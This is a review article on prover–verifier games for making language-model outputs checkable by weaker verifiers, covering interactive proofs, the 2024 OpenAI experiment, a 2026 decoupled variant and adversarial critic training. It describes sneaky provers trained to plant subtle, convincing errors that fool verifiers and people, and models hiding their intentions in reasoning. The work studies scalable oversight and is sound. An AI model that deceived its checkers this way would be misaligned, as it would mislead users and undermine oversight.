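# Research on prover–verifier games and neural interactive proofs since 2024

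## Interactive proofs and the 2024 OpenAI experiment

A prover–verifier game is a method of training AI systems so that a weaker party can check a stronger one's claims. The stronger party, the prover, is untrusted. It gives an answer and argues for it, and the weaker but trusted party, the verifier, decides whether to accept. Training rewards the prover for convincing the verifier and the verifier for judging correctly. If the training works, the prover learns to write arguments that the verifier can follow, and the verifier learns to accept only sound arguments.

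The method addresses a practical difficulty with large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model can write a long solution to a problem that its user could not have solved, and the user then has to decide whether to believe it. Written reasoning helps only if it is legible, which in this field means that a reader can tell whether it is sound. Legibility matters more as models outperform the people who supervise them.

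In July 2024 a team at OpenAI tested a prover–verifier game on language models solving school mathematics problems. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that people could check the game-trained model's solutions more easily than those of a model trained only to get answers right, but the game-trained model solved fewer problems. Kirchner told VentureBeat that the team wanted to publish quickly so that others could learn about the legibility problem and help solve it (*OpenAI used a game to help AI models explain themselves better*, 2024). The idea behind the experiment is much older than language models and comes from complexity theory, the part of computer science that studies how hard problems are to solve and to check.

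### Interactive proofs

In an ordinary written proof, one party writes the proof and another reads it. The complexity class NP formalizes this arrangement as the set of problems for which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. In *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) extended the arrangement to what they named an interactive proof system. Their verifier can ask questions, toss coins that the prover does not see, and tolerate a very small chance of error. The prover may have unlimited computing power, but the verifier must finish in time polynomial in the length of the problem.

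The standard example concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the points of one gives the other. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by giving the renaming, but there is no obvious equivalent for showing that they are not. Graphs with 20 points allow about 2.4 billion billion renamings, and nobody knows a general form of short certificate that rules them all out.

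*Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, describes an interactive proof that two graphs differ by more than the names of their points. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to pick one of the graphs, shuffles the names of its points at random, and asks the prover which graph the shuffled one came from. The verifier rejects the claim that the graphs differ if the answer is wrong, and otherwise repeats the test with a new coin toss.

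Suppose the graphs really do differ; say one is a chain of four points and the other a star with three arms. Shuffling the names does not hide the shape, so the prover can always tell which graph the verifier picked and answers correctly in every round. Now suppose the graphs are the same up to renaming and the prover is lying. A shuffled copy of one looks exactly like a shuffled copy of the other, so it carries no information about which graph the verifier picked. Even with unlimited computing power, the prover can only guess, and it passes each round with probability 1/2. A cheating prover passes k independent rounds with probability 2⁻ᵏ, which is about one in a thousand for ten rounds and one in a million for twenty.

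The verifier in this exchange never works out whether the graphs match; it only shuffles, asks and compares two bits. De Castro (2017) points out in *Lecture 6*, from an MIT course on randomness, that the verifier must keep its coin secret, because a prover that saw the coin could simply repeat it. A different protocol for the same problem works with public coins. Graph isomorphism itself is easier than it once looked. Bun (2023), in *Arthur-Merlin Proofs*, cites an algorithm by László Babai that solves it in quasi-polynomial time, a little slower than polynomial. Interaction helps with many other problems too. With enough rounds, a polynomial-time verifier can check the answer to any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

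An exchange is a proof if it is complete and sound. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) state both properties with explicit error rates, ε_c and ε_s, in *Neural Interactive Proofs*. Completeness means that when the claim is true and the prover argues honestly, the verifier accepts with probability at least 1 − ε_c. Soundness means that when the claim is false, the verifier rejects with probability at least 1 − ε_s, whatever the prover does. The two error rates must sum to less than 1. In the graph protocol, ε_c is zero and ε_s is 2⁻ᵏ.

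Completeness requires one good prover to exist, while soundness must hold against every possible prover, including ones that nobody has thought of. For the graph protocol, a short probability calculation proves soundness. No such calculation is available for a neural network that has learned to judge arguments from examples, so researchers can only attack it and see how long it withstands the attacks.

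### The 2021 game and the order of moves

In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021), Anil, Zhang and colleagues at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute used neural networks as both prover and verifier. In complexity theory, a person designs the protocol and then proves it sound, but the researchers wanted the networks to learn a protocol by playing the game. The verifier's goal is to answer a yes-or-no question correctly. The prover sends it a single message, with the goal of making it answer "yes" whatever the correct answer is. Their goals agree when the correct answer is yes and conflict when it is no. These two cases correspond to completeness and soundness, respectively.

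Whether such a game has a good outcome depends on which player commits first. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, commits to the strategy that is best for it given that the other player, the follower, will make its own best reply. In a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium, the verifier commits to a rule for accepting arguments, and the prover then looks for an argument that the rule accepts. The prover will exploit any gap in the rule, so the verifier's best choice is a rule without gaps. Anil and colleagues proved that if the verifier also commits before it sees the problem, these equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols. Hammond and Adam-Day later showed that this result depends on narrow assumptions about the players' strategies.

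Other orders of play can fail to produce a good protocol. If the prover leads, its best strategy is to reveal nothing, because its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the verifier assigns to "yes". When the right answer is "yes" in half of all cases, an uninformative prover leaves the verifier at 0.5 every time, for a loss of about 0.69. A prover whose messages moved the verifier to 0.9 on the "yes" cases and 0.1 on the "no" cases would have an average loss of about 1.20. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone". If the verifier sees the problem before it picks a strategy, it can choose to give that problem's right answer whatever the prover says, so no protocol develops. If both players choose their strategies at once, a good protocol is one stable outcome, but so is a verifier that ignores the prover.

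Anil and colleagues tested the idea on toy tasks. In one of them, the verifier had to identify the colour of a small plus sign in a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue squares, but it could look at only part of the grid and relied on the prover's messages to decide where to look. After training, they froze the verifier and either trained the prover further or searched directly for messages that would make the verifier output "yes". The frozen verifier's precision, the share of its "yes" answers that were right, stayed at 1.0 against the stronger prover and 0.99 against the searched-for messages. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover had learned to accept any message, and its precision fell to zero under both attacks.

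### How Kirchner and colleagues set up the game

The verifier in the OpenAI experiment was a language model that read a worked solution to a mathematics problem and scored how likely it was to be correct. Kirchner and colleagues combined a public collection of grade-school word problems with 100,000 problems generated with ChatGPT, then split the set in half so that the prover and the verifier never trained on the same problem. A solution counted as correct if its final answer matched the known one, so flawed reasoning that reached the right number passed as correct in training.

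Both models came from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. In the main runs, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute, the computation used in a model's initial training on text. A single large model played two prover roles under different instructions. It earned reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and incorrect ones in the sneaky role. The sneaky instructions describe the task as creating a study aid, in which the model must include a subtle flaw that changes the answer and must not point it out.

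The theory behind this design places two conditions on the prover's reward r(v, q). Here v is the verifier's score, between 0 and 1, and q is 1 if the solution fits the prover's role (correct for helpful, incorrect for sneaky) and 0 if it does not. First, r(v₁, 1) must exceed r(v₂, 0) for all scores v₁ and v₂, so a solution that fits the role always gets a higher reward than one that does not. Second, r(v₁, 1) must exceed r(v₂, 1) whenever v₁ is greater than v₂, so among solutions that fit the role, the more convincing one gets the higher reward. The verifier minimises its classification error on an even mixture of helpful and sneaky solutions.

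Under these conditions, Kirchner and colleagues proved that the verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibria are the checkable outcomes, meaning those that are complete and sound. A verifier that judged every solution correctly would have zero loss, so a verifier that leads and plays optimally must also have zero loss. If it gave a wrong solution a score above zero, the sneaky prover, which replies optimally, would switch to that solution, and the verifier's loss would no longer be zero. The proof assumes that provers can produce any solution, which real language models cannot do. Training also may not reach an equilibrium, so the theorem motivates the experiment but does not guarantee its results.

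Their definitions also depart from the classical ones. Soundness covers only provers from the same family of models as the helpful one. Completeness requires the helpful prover to solve every problem correctly and the verifier to accept every solution. Kim and Lee (2026) object in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that this mixes up correctness with checkability, since a model can get some problems wrong and still give perfectly checkable proofs on the rest.

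Training ran in rounds. In each round, the verifier first trained on pairs of solutions, learning to score the correct one above the incorrect one. The prover then trained against that verifier by reinforcement learning, trying out solutions and strengthening whatever earned reward, usually until the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as high as the helpful prover's right ones. The prover's solutions were added to the verifier's training data for the next round, so tricks that had worked before stopped working. Both models restarted from their original state every round, so only the growing mixture of examples carried over.

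### A reward that puts convincingness first

The reward that worked best in practice violates one of the theory's conditions. For a given problem and role, the prover writes a batch of solutions, and the training program subtracts the batch's average verifier score from each solution's score. A solution at or below the average gets −1, whether it is right or wrong. A solution above the average gets the difference as a reward if it fits the role, and the same amount as a penalty if it does not. The table applies the rule to four made-up solutions.

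| Score relative to the average | Final answer | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2.0 | correct | +2.0 | −2.0 |
| +0.5 | wrong | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| −0.5 | correct | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| −2.0 | wrong | −1.0 | −1.0 |

In the helpful role, the mildly convincing wrong solution gets a higher reward (−0.5) than the unconvincing correct one (−1.0), which should never happen under the theory. Kirchner and colleagues deliberately put convincingness ahead of playing the assigned role because training went badly with a reward that followed the theory more closely. That reward was the verifier's score for any solution that fitted the role and −2 for any that did not. With it, the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool from one round to the next.

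Kirchner and colleagues' explanation is that the two roles drifted into different writing styles, so a verifier could score well in training by recognising the style, without learning any mathematics. To test this, they trained a very small model to guess which role had written a given solution. Under the convincingness-first reward, the model guessed almost perfectly late in the first round but was close to chance by the last. Under the alternative reward, the roles stayed easy to tell apart throughout. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that better tuning might have made the alternative work.

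### What training for correctness alone did to human checking

For comparison, the team trained the same prover without a verifier, rewarding it only for correct final answers. It became much better at solving the problems, but its solutions became much harder to read. They grew longer because the model solved each question in several ways, and late in training they were largely unintelligible even when the answer was right.

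To measure the effect on readers, Kirchner and colleagues hired 75 contractors and gave them 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was valid, with no scratch paper, calculator or internet. The team randomly assigned them a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions from the starting model, two stages of correctness-only training and each round of the game. Nobody told them whether they had judged correctly, and none worked for more than four hours in total. The team removed four people whose judgements were no better than chance and collected 15,983 judgements.

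The contractors did well with solutions from the starting model but became slower and less accurate with solutions from correctness-only training. The decline was largest on questions the model could not reliably solve, where readers most need to catch mistakes. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), reports nearly twice as many errors. This is the best supported of the human results because it comes from the larger and better designed study and the difference is big. However, it depends on the 45-second time limit, which is very short for a solution that works through a problem several times, and the study cannot distinguish readers who were confused from those who ran out of time. The study also leaves out problems that yielded only correct or only incorrect solutions, about a third in each round.

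### The verifier grew harder to fool

Over successive rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training steps to find wrong solutions that convinced the verifier. That alone proves little, because one model played both the sneaky and helpful roles, and what it learned in one may have hurt its performance in the other. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained new attackers against the verifiers from five rounds. Two groups played only the sneaky role, one with the convincingness-first reward and the other with the alternative reward. A third group had no assigned role and was rewarded only for the verifier's score.

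All three attacks generally took longer to break verifiers from later rounds, and larger verifiers were harder to break. After the initial round, no attack broke a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute within 8,000 steps. Two of the three attacks could still break verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute until round 4. In a separate test, verifiers scored a pool of solutions, half of them correct, and those from later rounds more often gave the top score to a correct solution.

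These results are evidence that the verifier became more robust, which is a much weaker property than soundness. An attack that fails after 8,000 steps might succeed after 80,000. Kirchner and colleagues did not try the standard attacks from research on adversarial examples, such as those that use the verifier's internal workings, and they describe their tests as far from complete. The results do support the narrower claim that fooling a late verifier takes more compute than fooling an early one.

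### From small models to people

The result that attracted the most interest was that training a prover to convince a small language model also helped humans check its solutions. The helpful prover received no human feedback on clarity, yet contractors judged its solutions more accurately and quickly over successive rounds. By the end, they judged them about as well as the starting model's solutions, while the helpful prover solved considerably more problems than the starting model had. The game preserved legibility that correctness-only training destroyed, but it did not make the solutions more legible than the starting model's.

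One of OpenAI's published examples illustrates the change. The problem is to find the age of Shawna's father, who is five times as old as Shawna. She is three times as old as Aliya, who is 3. The starting model answers in two terse lines. After five rounds, the helpful prover names each person in turn, does one multiplication per step and arrives at 45.

Kirchner and colleagues report that when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions were harder for the small verifier to catch, they were also harder for people to catch. The examples make this plausible. An early sneaky solution to a problem about three exams contains many errors, including 45 + 90 = 110. A later one, about how much two flatmates pay for paint, adds up the floor areas correctly but then divides 1,150 by 400 and gets 3.25 instead of 2.875. The rest of the solution follows consistently from that error, giving four gallons instead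 of three and a share of $100 instead of $75. Ratings by GPT-4 show a similar pattern, with the average passage in a sneaky solution becoming sounder over the rounds while the worst passage stayed bad.

The human evidence on the sneaky prover is much weaker, because it comes from an earlier pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues themselves call potentially flawed. Ten contractors judged the rounds in order over a month, with one minute per solution. Their accuracy on sneaky solutions fell in later rounds, but the study's design makes it impossible to tell whether this was because the flaws became subtler or because the contractors grew tired. The paper's abstract nevertheless presents the decline alongside the better supported result for the helpful prover.

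The same pilot included a variant with no roles, in which the prover simply maximised the verifier's score. The verifier became somewhat more robust, but the contractors' accuracy did not change significantly. If this result held, it would suggest that clearer solutions come from something in the contest between the helpful and sneaky roles, and not from a more robust verifier alone. It is a hint at most, because the pilot had only ten contractors and a confounded order.

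### Verifiers of the wrong size

The game worked only when the verifier was weaker than the prover by a suitable margin. Kirchner and colleagues saw similar training behaviour with verifiers that had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's compute. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced a weak prover with poor legibility. In one sample from such a run, the prover answers the question about Shawna's father with a long string of sentences about introducing useful notations and concepts, then concludes that he paid 385 dollars. A verifier that small may be unable to check anything, in which case the prover learns to produce arbitrary noise.

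A verifier as large as the prover failed differently. The prover solved problems well, but its solutions were hard to read and the verifier did not become more robust in later rounds. The human data on legibility again come from the flawed pilot. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily anticipate the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself. They also concede that poor settings could explain both failures, since they tuned the mixture of training examples only for the verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute and reused it for the others. It is not known whether the useful size gap stays the same for stronger provers, which matters if the small verifier is meant to stand in for a person.

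### The need for known answers

The procedure requires an answer key, both to train the verifier to recognize correct solutions and to reward the provers for fitting their roles. School mathematics has such a key, but the problems people most want help checking often don't. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained to write legible solutions to problems with known answers will also do so for problems without them, but they trained on a single dataset and did not test this. They suggest that in future work the verifier could use other signals, such as whether repeated attempts agree.

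The dataset was also easy, with short and fairly standard solutions. The starting model had already seen human-written mathematics, including some of the training problems, but training went similarly when repeated with a model that had no such preparation. Harder mathematics, programming and questions of judgement remained untested in 2024.

### The legibility tax

The helpful prover became more accurate over the rounds but never matched the model trained for correctness alone. Kim and Lee read the published result as about 60% accuracy for the helpful prover and 80% for the correctness-only model. In its own summary, OpenAI reported that the game kept half of the improvement from correctness-only training. If both descriptions are right, the starting model solved roughly 40% of the problems. The legibility tax, which is the accuracy a model gives up to be checkable as well as correct, was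 about 20 percentage points in this experiment.

A loss of accuracy that large would discourage people from using the method in a product, so it matters whether the loss is inherent or results from the experiment's design. Kirchner and colleagues point to features of their set-up that may have inflated it. The helpful prover's accuracy dropped towards the end of each round, possibly because it shared its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, with a sneaky prover that was learning to get answers wrong. More fundamentally, the model had to solve the problem and explain the solution readably in the same text. Language models do much of their working-out in the text they write, so pressure to make that text readable may restrict the working-out. The team therefore said that its estimate of the trade-off might be too pessimistic. It proposed letting one model solve the problem without having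 to write readably while another turns the result into a readable proof, an idea that Kim and Lee took up in 2026.

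## Separating the solver from the explainer on school mathematics

Kirchner and colleagues proposed separating a model's reasoning from its proof, partly to recover the lost accuracy. They also wanted to keep the reasoning honest, because a model that is rewarded or penalised for its reasoning during training may learn to hide its intentions there.

In February 2026, Kim and Lee, at KAIST in South Korea, tested a version of this idea on small models. They also re-implemented the 2024 game for comparison, so their paper is the closest yet to a replication of the OpenAI experiment. Their system almost eliminated the loss of accuracy, but most of that result follows from its design. They did not measure whether the second model's proofs were easier to check.

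### The decoupled game

Kim and Lee call their method a decoupled prover–verifier game. They first train a language model, the solver, only to reach correct answers, and then freeze it. A second model, the translator, reads the problem and the solver's solution and writes a new solution for the verifier. The verifier scores how likely the new solution's final answer is to be correct.

The translator has two roles, much like the prover in the 2024 game. In the faithful role it argues for the solver's answer, right or wrong, and in the sneaky role it argues for a wrong answer. Kim and Lee give the sneaky translator the correct answer, because otherwise it would have to solve the problem itself to know which answer to avoid.

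In one example, people borrowed 42 books from a library yesterday and three times as many today, and the solver has to find the total. The correct answer is 42 + 126 = 168. If the solver answers 168, the faithful translator argues for 168 and the sneaky translator argues for some other number. If the solver omits the final addition and answers 126, both translators argue for wrong answers, possibly the same one.

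A translation counts as "faithful" here if its final answer matches the solver's. The translator is also told to keep the solver's reasoning, but the reward checks only the answer, so the translator could substitute a different argument without being penalized. This hardly matters to a reader who wants to know whether 168 is right, but it matters more for the worry about hidden intentions, because a polished translation may reveal nothing about how the solver got its answer.

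### Completeness without correctness

Kim and Lee drop the 2024 requirement that a complete prover solve every problem correctly. In their version, completeness means that the verifier accepts every translation whose final answer is correct, and soundness means that it rejects every text with a wrong final answer, whatever model wrote it.

A solver that is right on 57 problems out of 100 can therefore be part of a checkable system if the verifier accepts the translations of those 57 solutions and can never be made to accept a wrong answer. This is closer to what a user needs from a checker, which is to know which answers to trust.

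The change also lets some useless systems count as complete and sound. A solver that is always wrong, paired with a verifier that rejects everything, meets both conditions because there are no correct answers to accept. Checkability therefore no longer implies anything about accuracy, which has to come entirely from the solver.

### Rewarding the translator

The translator writes four versions of each solver solution for each role. The training program converts the verifier's scores to logits, a scale on which 0 stands for a probability of one half, 2 for about 0.88 and −3 for about 0.05. It then subtracts the average of the four logits from each one and divides the result by their standard deviation.

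A translation gets −2 if it breaks its role, such as a faithful one that changes the solver's answer, or if it scores at or below the average. A sneaky translation that keeps to its role and scores above the average gets its normalised score. A faithful translation that does the same gets its normalised score if the solver was right and the negative of that score if the solver was wrong.

If four faithful translations with logits of 2, 1, 0 and −3 all keep the solver's answer, the logits have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1.87.

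| Verifier's logit | Normalised score | Reward if the solver is right | Reward if the solver is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.07 | 1.07 | −1.07 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.53 | −0.53 |
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| −3 | −1.60 | −2 | −2 |

The last column only weakly discourages convincing arguments for wrong answers. Both above-average translations still do better than the unconvincing ones. With four samples, a normalised score cannot exceed the square root of 3, about 1.73, so the penalty for convincingness is always smaller than the flat penalty of 2.

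The learning algorithm, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, compares each output's reward with the average of the other three and makes the output more likely if its reward is higher. When the solver is wrong, the differences for the four translations in the table are about +0.44, +1.16, −0.80 and −0.80. Training therefore makes even the most convincing argument for the wrong answer more likely, though it reinforces the second most convincing more strongly.

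The faithful translator also does not know whether the solver is right and, unless it can work this out, it faces an average of the last two columns. With a solver that is right 57% of the time, that average is about 0.15 for the most convincing translation, 0.07 for the next and −2 for the others, so the translator does best by always being as convincing as possible. A translator that could spot the solver's mistakes would do slightly better by toning down its argument in those cases, but not so far that it fell below the average.

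This reward violates both conditions the theory places on rewards. When the solver is wrong, a faithful translation can earn less for being more convincing, and an unconvincing faithful translation earns −2, the same as an unfaithful one.

The flat penalty for broken roles resembles the alternative reward that worked badly in 2024. That reward may have worked badly because the verifier learned to recognise each role's style. Kim and Lee do not report testing for this problem.

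### Training and results

Kim and Lee built both the solver and the translator from Llama-2-7b-chat, a seven-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023. Their verifier started as Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The problems came from GSM8K-Aug, an enlarged version of the standard GSM8K collection of school word problems. They used 16,000 problems, half for the verifier and half for the solver and translator, and sampled 16 solutions from the solver for each problem.

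The translator and verifier restarted from their original state in each of the game's eight rounds, as in 2024. The verifier trained on translations from all rounds so far, with each round weighted twice as heavily as the one before. The newest round therefore supplied about half of the training mixture, and by round 7 the original translators supplied less than 0.5%. Kirchner and colleagues had weighted previous rounds equally. Kim and Lee's weighting helps the verifier keep up with new tricks but gives it less practice against old ones.

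The accuracies on 1,024 test problems were as follows.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained for correctness | 57.0% |
| Faithful translator | 56.9% |
| Re-implemented 2024 game | 22.3% |

The solver's and translator's scores differed by one problem. The translator's final answer matched the solver's in all but two of the 1,024 cases (99.8%).

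The sneaky translator needed more training steps to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round than in the first. Kim and Lee take this as a sign that the verifier had become more robust, but unlike Kirchner and colleagues, they did not check this by training separate attackers. They also plot only the first two rounds, so their result agrees with the 2024 finding but adds little support to it.

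### Copying the answer

The translator keeps the solver's accuracy because it is given the solver's answer and instructed to copy it at the end. A short program that pasted the solver's answer under any text would have had the same accuracy. This experiment was therefore almost guaranteed to show no legibility tax, and that result is informative only if the translations are also easier to check than the original solutions.

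Kim and Lee offer little evidence on that point. They acknowledge that they ran no study with human readers, and they do not report how often the verifier accepted correct translations or rejected incorrect ones. Their evidence consists of sample outputs and the observation that translations became shorter and more structured over the rounds.

The samples for the library problem are not reassuring. Before training, the faithful translator is wordy but includes every step, ending with 42 + 126 = 168. By round 8, it states that people borrowed 42 books yesterday, calculates that they borrowed 3 × 42 = 126 today, and gives the answer as 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's round 8 solution contains the same two steps but gives the answer as 126.

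The two solutions differ mainly in their final number, and the wrong number follows more naturally from the preceding steps. A reader checking line by line would find no false calculation in either solution. They could tell which was wrong only by rereading the question and noticing that it asks for a total. The faithful version is shorter than it was before training, but harder to check.

The trained solver's own solution to this problem was already clear. It has three numbered steps and includes the final addition. A translator was meant to fix the illegibility that correctness training caused in the OpenAI experiment, but this solution shows none of it, and the translator removed a step. One example is not enough to show how readable the solver's work was in general.

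### The joint game as a comparison

Kim and Lee's re-implementation of the 2024 game, in which one model both solves the problem and writes the proof, reached 22.3% accuracy, almost 35 percentage points below the trained solver. The gap in the original experiment was about 20 points. Kim and Lee's model kept roughly a quarter of the improvement from correctness training, while OpenAI's kept half.

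The shortfall is in the same direction as in the original study. The helpful prover's accuracy also began to fall partway through a training round, as Kirchner and colleagues had found. Both results modestly support the legibility tax, and they come from a second team using openly available models.

The size of the gap is much less trustworthy. Kim and Lee changed the learning algorithm, the verifier's training objective and the prompts. They also changed the reward scaling and gave the sneaky prover the correct answer, because training was otherwise too slow. They stopped this version at round 4 because the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's scores within the time allowed, whereas the decoupled game ran for eight rounds.

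The game is supposed to produce a sneaky prover that cannot catch up, so stopping at that point does not mean the training had failed. However, it is unclear whether the helpful prover would have improved with more rounds, as OpenAI's did.

The decoupled system also writes a full solution first and then a separate proof, each up to 2,048 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), whereas the joint prover has to solve the problem within the proof itself. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the joint prover's lack of prior reasoning could be another main cause of the tax.

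A fairer test would let the joint prover reason privately before writing its proof and would reward it for both correctness and convincingness. If its accuracy then rose close to 57%, the lack of private reasoning would explain most of the gap. Otherwise, the conflict between the two goals would be the more likely cause. Until someone runs that test, the experiment shows that a two-stage system can avoid the loss of accuracy but doesn't explain why it occurs in the one-stage system.

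Kim and Lee also do not compare the trained translator's explanations with those of an untrained model, which can already rewrite a solution when asked. Training made the translator copy the solver's answer more reliably, but playing against a verifier may not have made its explanations any better.

### How weak the verifier was

The game is meant for a verifier that could not have solved the problem alone. Kim and Lee's verifier is much smaller than their solver, but its starting model was probably better at school mathematics than the solver's. For the verifier's starting model, Qwen2-1.5B, the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) reports a score of 58.5% on GSM8K, while the later *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) reports 46.9%. For the solver's, the seven-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2, *Llama 2* (2023) reports 14.6%. Correctness training raised the solver's score to 57.0%, about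 the same as the higher score for Qwen2-1.5B.

These scores are not strictly comparable because the test sets and prompts differ. Models also usually write out their working on such tests, whereas the verifier only produces a score. Even so, it is doubtful that the verifier was the weaker party in any way that matters for school mathematics.

A capable verifier can sometimes judge a solution by working out the answer itself and comparing it with the solution's last line. The translator would then not need to show every step, which would explain why the library solution lost its final addition but kept the correct answer. Kim and Lee do not test this explanation. One test would be to give the verifier a correct final answer with irrelevant or missing steps and see whether the score drops.

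Another concern is that in 2024 the game worked poorly when the verifier was as large as the prover. Kim and Lee also tried a smaller verifier, Qwen2-0.5B, but saw limited improvement in legibility. Qwen2-0.5B still scored 36.5% on GSM8K in Alibaba's tests, well above the solver's starting score.

The models were also out of date by 2026. Qwen2.5-1.5B, which came out in 2024 and is the same size as the verifier, scored 68.5% on GSM8K without any of Kim and Lee's training, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 85.4%. Kim and Lee did not test a stronger solver on harder problems, where solutions would be longer and less orderly and a translator would have more to do.

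### What the theorem assumes

Kim and Lee prove that the verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibria of their game are exactly the outcomes with a faithful translator and a complete and sound verifier. Their argument largely follows the 2024 proof. It starts from the fact that a perfect classifier, which gives every correct solution a 1 and every incorrect one a 0, would have zero loss.

One new step in the proof shows that the faithful translator keeps the solver's answer at equilibrium, because if it changed the answer, it could earn more by changing it back. The proof also has to handle a wrong solver, a case that did not arise in 2024 because the equilibrium prover was always right. Both translators are then trying to get a wrong answer accepted. At equilibrium both fail, so the verifier's loss stays at zero.

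The theorem assumes a verifier that can classify every solution perfectly, but such a verifier would not need a proof, so the game would be unnecessary. In this game, a solution counts as correct if its final answer is correct, whatever the steps look like. The verifier could therefore solve the library problem alone by trying 1, 2, 3 and so on until it reached 168.

The 2024 theorem depends on the same assumption without stating it. It explicitly requires only that the provers can produce any solution and that each problem has at least one correct and one incorrect solution. The proof then takes the verifier's loss at equilibrium to be zero, which is justified only if some available verifier can achieve zero loss. Kim and Lee inherited this gap and made it easier to see by naming the perfect classifier.

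Both theorems would hold under the weaker assumption that some available verifier rejects every wrong answer and accepts at least one well-written proof of each right answer that the prover has to defend. Such a verifier may reject a bare "168" and accept it only when every step is shown, so it does not need to know the answer in advance. The optimal verifier would still have zero loss, and the rest of each theorem's proof would stay the same.

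Experiments must determine whether a small language model can be that verifier, even for school mathematics. If it cannot, the best available verifier is the one with the lowest average loss, but it may still accept some wrong solutions every time they appear. Hammond and Adam-Day consider worst-case loss instead. Neither theorem limits how bad the remaining errors can be, and a translator trained to be convincing will tend to find these errors.

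### Faithful translations of wrong answers

On Kim and Lee's test set, the translator gave wrong answers to about 441 of the 1,024 problems. In nearly all of these, it presented the solver's wrong answer as clearly as it could, as intended. In theory, the verifier would reject all 441 and the user would know not to rely on them. The most important figure missing from the paper is the number the verifier accepted, which determines how many well-presented mistakes would reach a reader.

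Evidence from another field suggests that such mistakes do harm. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 American adults answered hard factual questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional AI system. The participants did not know that the system was right half the time. Only some of its answers came with an explanation.

Explanations made participants more willing to accept the system's answer, whether it was right or wrong. When the system gave no sources, an explanation raised participants' accuracy from 67.2% to 78.2% if the answer was right, and lowered it from 21.8% to 17.2% if the answer was wrong. Participants also became more confident in their final answers, and the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question fell from 65.3% to 27.6%.

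The researchers had produced the wrong explanations by asking ChatGPT why the incorrect answer was correct. A faithful translator has much the same task when its solver is wrong. However, the participants mostly could not check the facts from the explanation alone, while a reader of a mathematical solution can redo the steps. Wrong explanations may therefore do less harm in mathematics to readers who redo the steps, but about as much to those who skim.

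Contradictions helped the participants notice errors. Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves; one claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil and then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Participants agreed with the system 69.7% of the time when its wrong explanation was inconsistent and 83.3% when it was consistent. The researchers did not plan these contradictions, and the questions with inconsistent explanations may have differed in other ways, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

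Training against a verifier tends to remove such clues. Before training, the sneaky translator's solution to the library problem gives 168 as the correct answer halfway through, then concludes with 210. By round 8, the contradiction is gone and the only remaining error is the missing addition. Training also discourages the faithful translator from revealing its solver's mistakes. If it pointed out that the solver had left out a step, the verifier would probably score its translation below the others, and the translator would receive −2.

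## Adversarial training of critics for mathematical reasoning

Kim and Lee still aimed for readable proofs but tried to avoid the loss of accuracy. Other researchers kept only the sneaky role, training one model to plant errors in solutions and another, the critic, to find them. The critic is a verifier that judges individual steps of reasoning. Nobody in this line of work rewards a prover for writing clearly.

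The main example is Self-Play Critic (*SPC*), from the University of Hong Kong, Tencent and other institutions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write that the OpenAI game improved legibility but made performance worse. They wanted a critic that could find mistakes in any model's reasoning, so they did not train a prover.

### Altering one step

Critics usually learn from steps that people have labelled as right or wrong, but this labelling is slow and expensive. Chen and colleagues' game produces labelled mistakes automatically. It starts from a solution in which a language model, the solver, reached the right answer. A program picks one step at random and passes it to the sneaky generator, along with the problem and the earlier steps. The generator chooses one of five types of error, such as a miscalculation or a misread condition, and rewrites the step to contain it.

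In the library problem, for instance, "they borrowed 3 × 42 = 126 books today" might become "they borrowed 42 + 3 = 45 books today". A solver that continued from that step would get a total of 87 instead of 168.

Some rewritten steps are harmless or still correct, and single steps have no answer key. Chen and colleagues therefore have the solver finish the problem repeatedly from both the original step and the rewritten one. They keep the pair only if the solver succeeds at least 75% of the time from the original step and never from the rewritten one.

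This filter is strict, but it measures whether a step makes the solver fail, which is not quite the same as whether the step is wrong. If the solver recovers from an error, the filter discards the error, although a good critic should catch it. A true but misleading step could pass. Small samples also add some noise, because a step from which the solver succeeds 30% of the time has about a 24% chance of producing no successes in four attempts.

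The critic receives the confirmed errors mixed with correct steps and writes a short critique that ends in a verdict. If it catches an error, it gets +1 and the generator gets −1, and if it misses the error, the rewards are reversed. The generator also gets −1 when its step fails the solver test. Without that penalty, the share of the generator's steps that derailed the solver fell from 21.5% before the game to 12.1%.

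The generator and critic both start as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the critic is no weaker than its opponent. Both are first trained in the ordinary way on examples built from PRM800K, OpenAI's collection of 800,000 human-labelled steps. The abstract's statement that the method removes the need for manual labels is true only of the adversarial game that follows this training.

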